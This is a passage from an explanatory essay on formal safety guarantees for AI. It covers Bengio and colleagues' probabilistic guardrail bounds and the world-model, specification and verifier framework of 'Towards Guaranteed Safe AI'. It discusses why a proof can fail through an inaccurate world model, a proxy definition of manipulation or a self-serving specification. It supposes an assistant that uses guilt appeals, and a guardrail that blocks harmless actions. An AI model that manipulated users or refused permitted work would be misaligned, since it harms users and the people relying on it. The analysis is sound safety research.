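R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with any given training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound, R times C, would be one in a million. Nobody has measured either number. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of danger, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination.

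The theorem doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or misuse. It also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, so it can't help if the data don't reveal the hazard. The paper states what its data pipeline must achieve, but doesn't give an algorithm for achieving it.

Both this proposal and the 2024 guardrail assume that one of the theories they consider is correct, but the real world may be more complicated than any of them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that their theories can be programs of any length, so every known scientific model is included. That makes the assumption more plausible, but adding theories lowers the prior of the true one, so the 2024 bound needs a smaller c. The guardrail must then account for less plausible theories and block more harmless actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list excessive caution and the need for a complete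 theory of the world among their open problems.

### Proofs and the safety specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider family of methods with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then either proves that the system meets the specification under the world model or bounds the probability that it fails to.

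This is most convincing for narrow tasks. For a machine that makes DNA, the specification could forbid sequences useful for producing pathogens, and the world model would relate molecular structure to disease. A proof could cover every request, including those that a safety test on sampled outputs might miss.

However, the proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof of safety over 1,000 steps guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that such models are still hard to build. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need a fairly predictable world, so an accurate model should be possible. That may be true, but people might not be able to check the AI's own model, even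 if it is accurate.

The greater difficulty with deception, manipulation and power-seeking is specifying them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe harm as a vague concept with disputed cases, and say that a rule that a system must never lie has similar problems. They also warn that Goodhart's law applies to measurable substitutes. If a definition of manipulation is faulty, a proof that relies on it has the same proxy error as a statistical test that does.

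Somebody also has to decide what the definition says. If the streaming company wrote the specification for its cancellation assistant, the company might allow appeals to guilt, and the proof would certify an assistant that uses them. Dalrymple and colleagues want societies to decide which risks are acceptable through collective deliberation. They argue that a written specification makes this easier because regulators and the public can read it and object to it, unlike a secret training process.

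That reply is convincing when the specification is a list of forbidden DNA sequences, but less so for manipulation, because nobody has written a precise formula for it. The paper describes one option, a logical formula whose key terms are learned by neural networks. The public could then read that the assistant must not "manipulate" anyone, but the meaning of the word would depend on a network they couldn't inspect.
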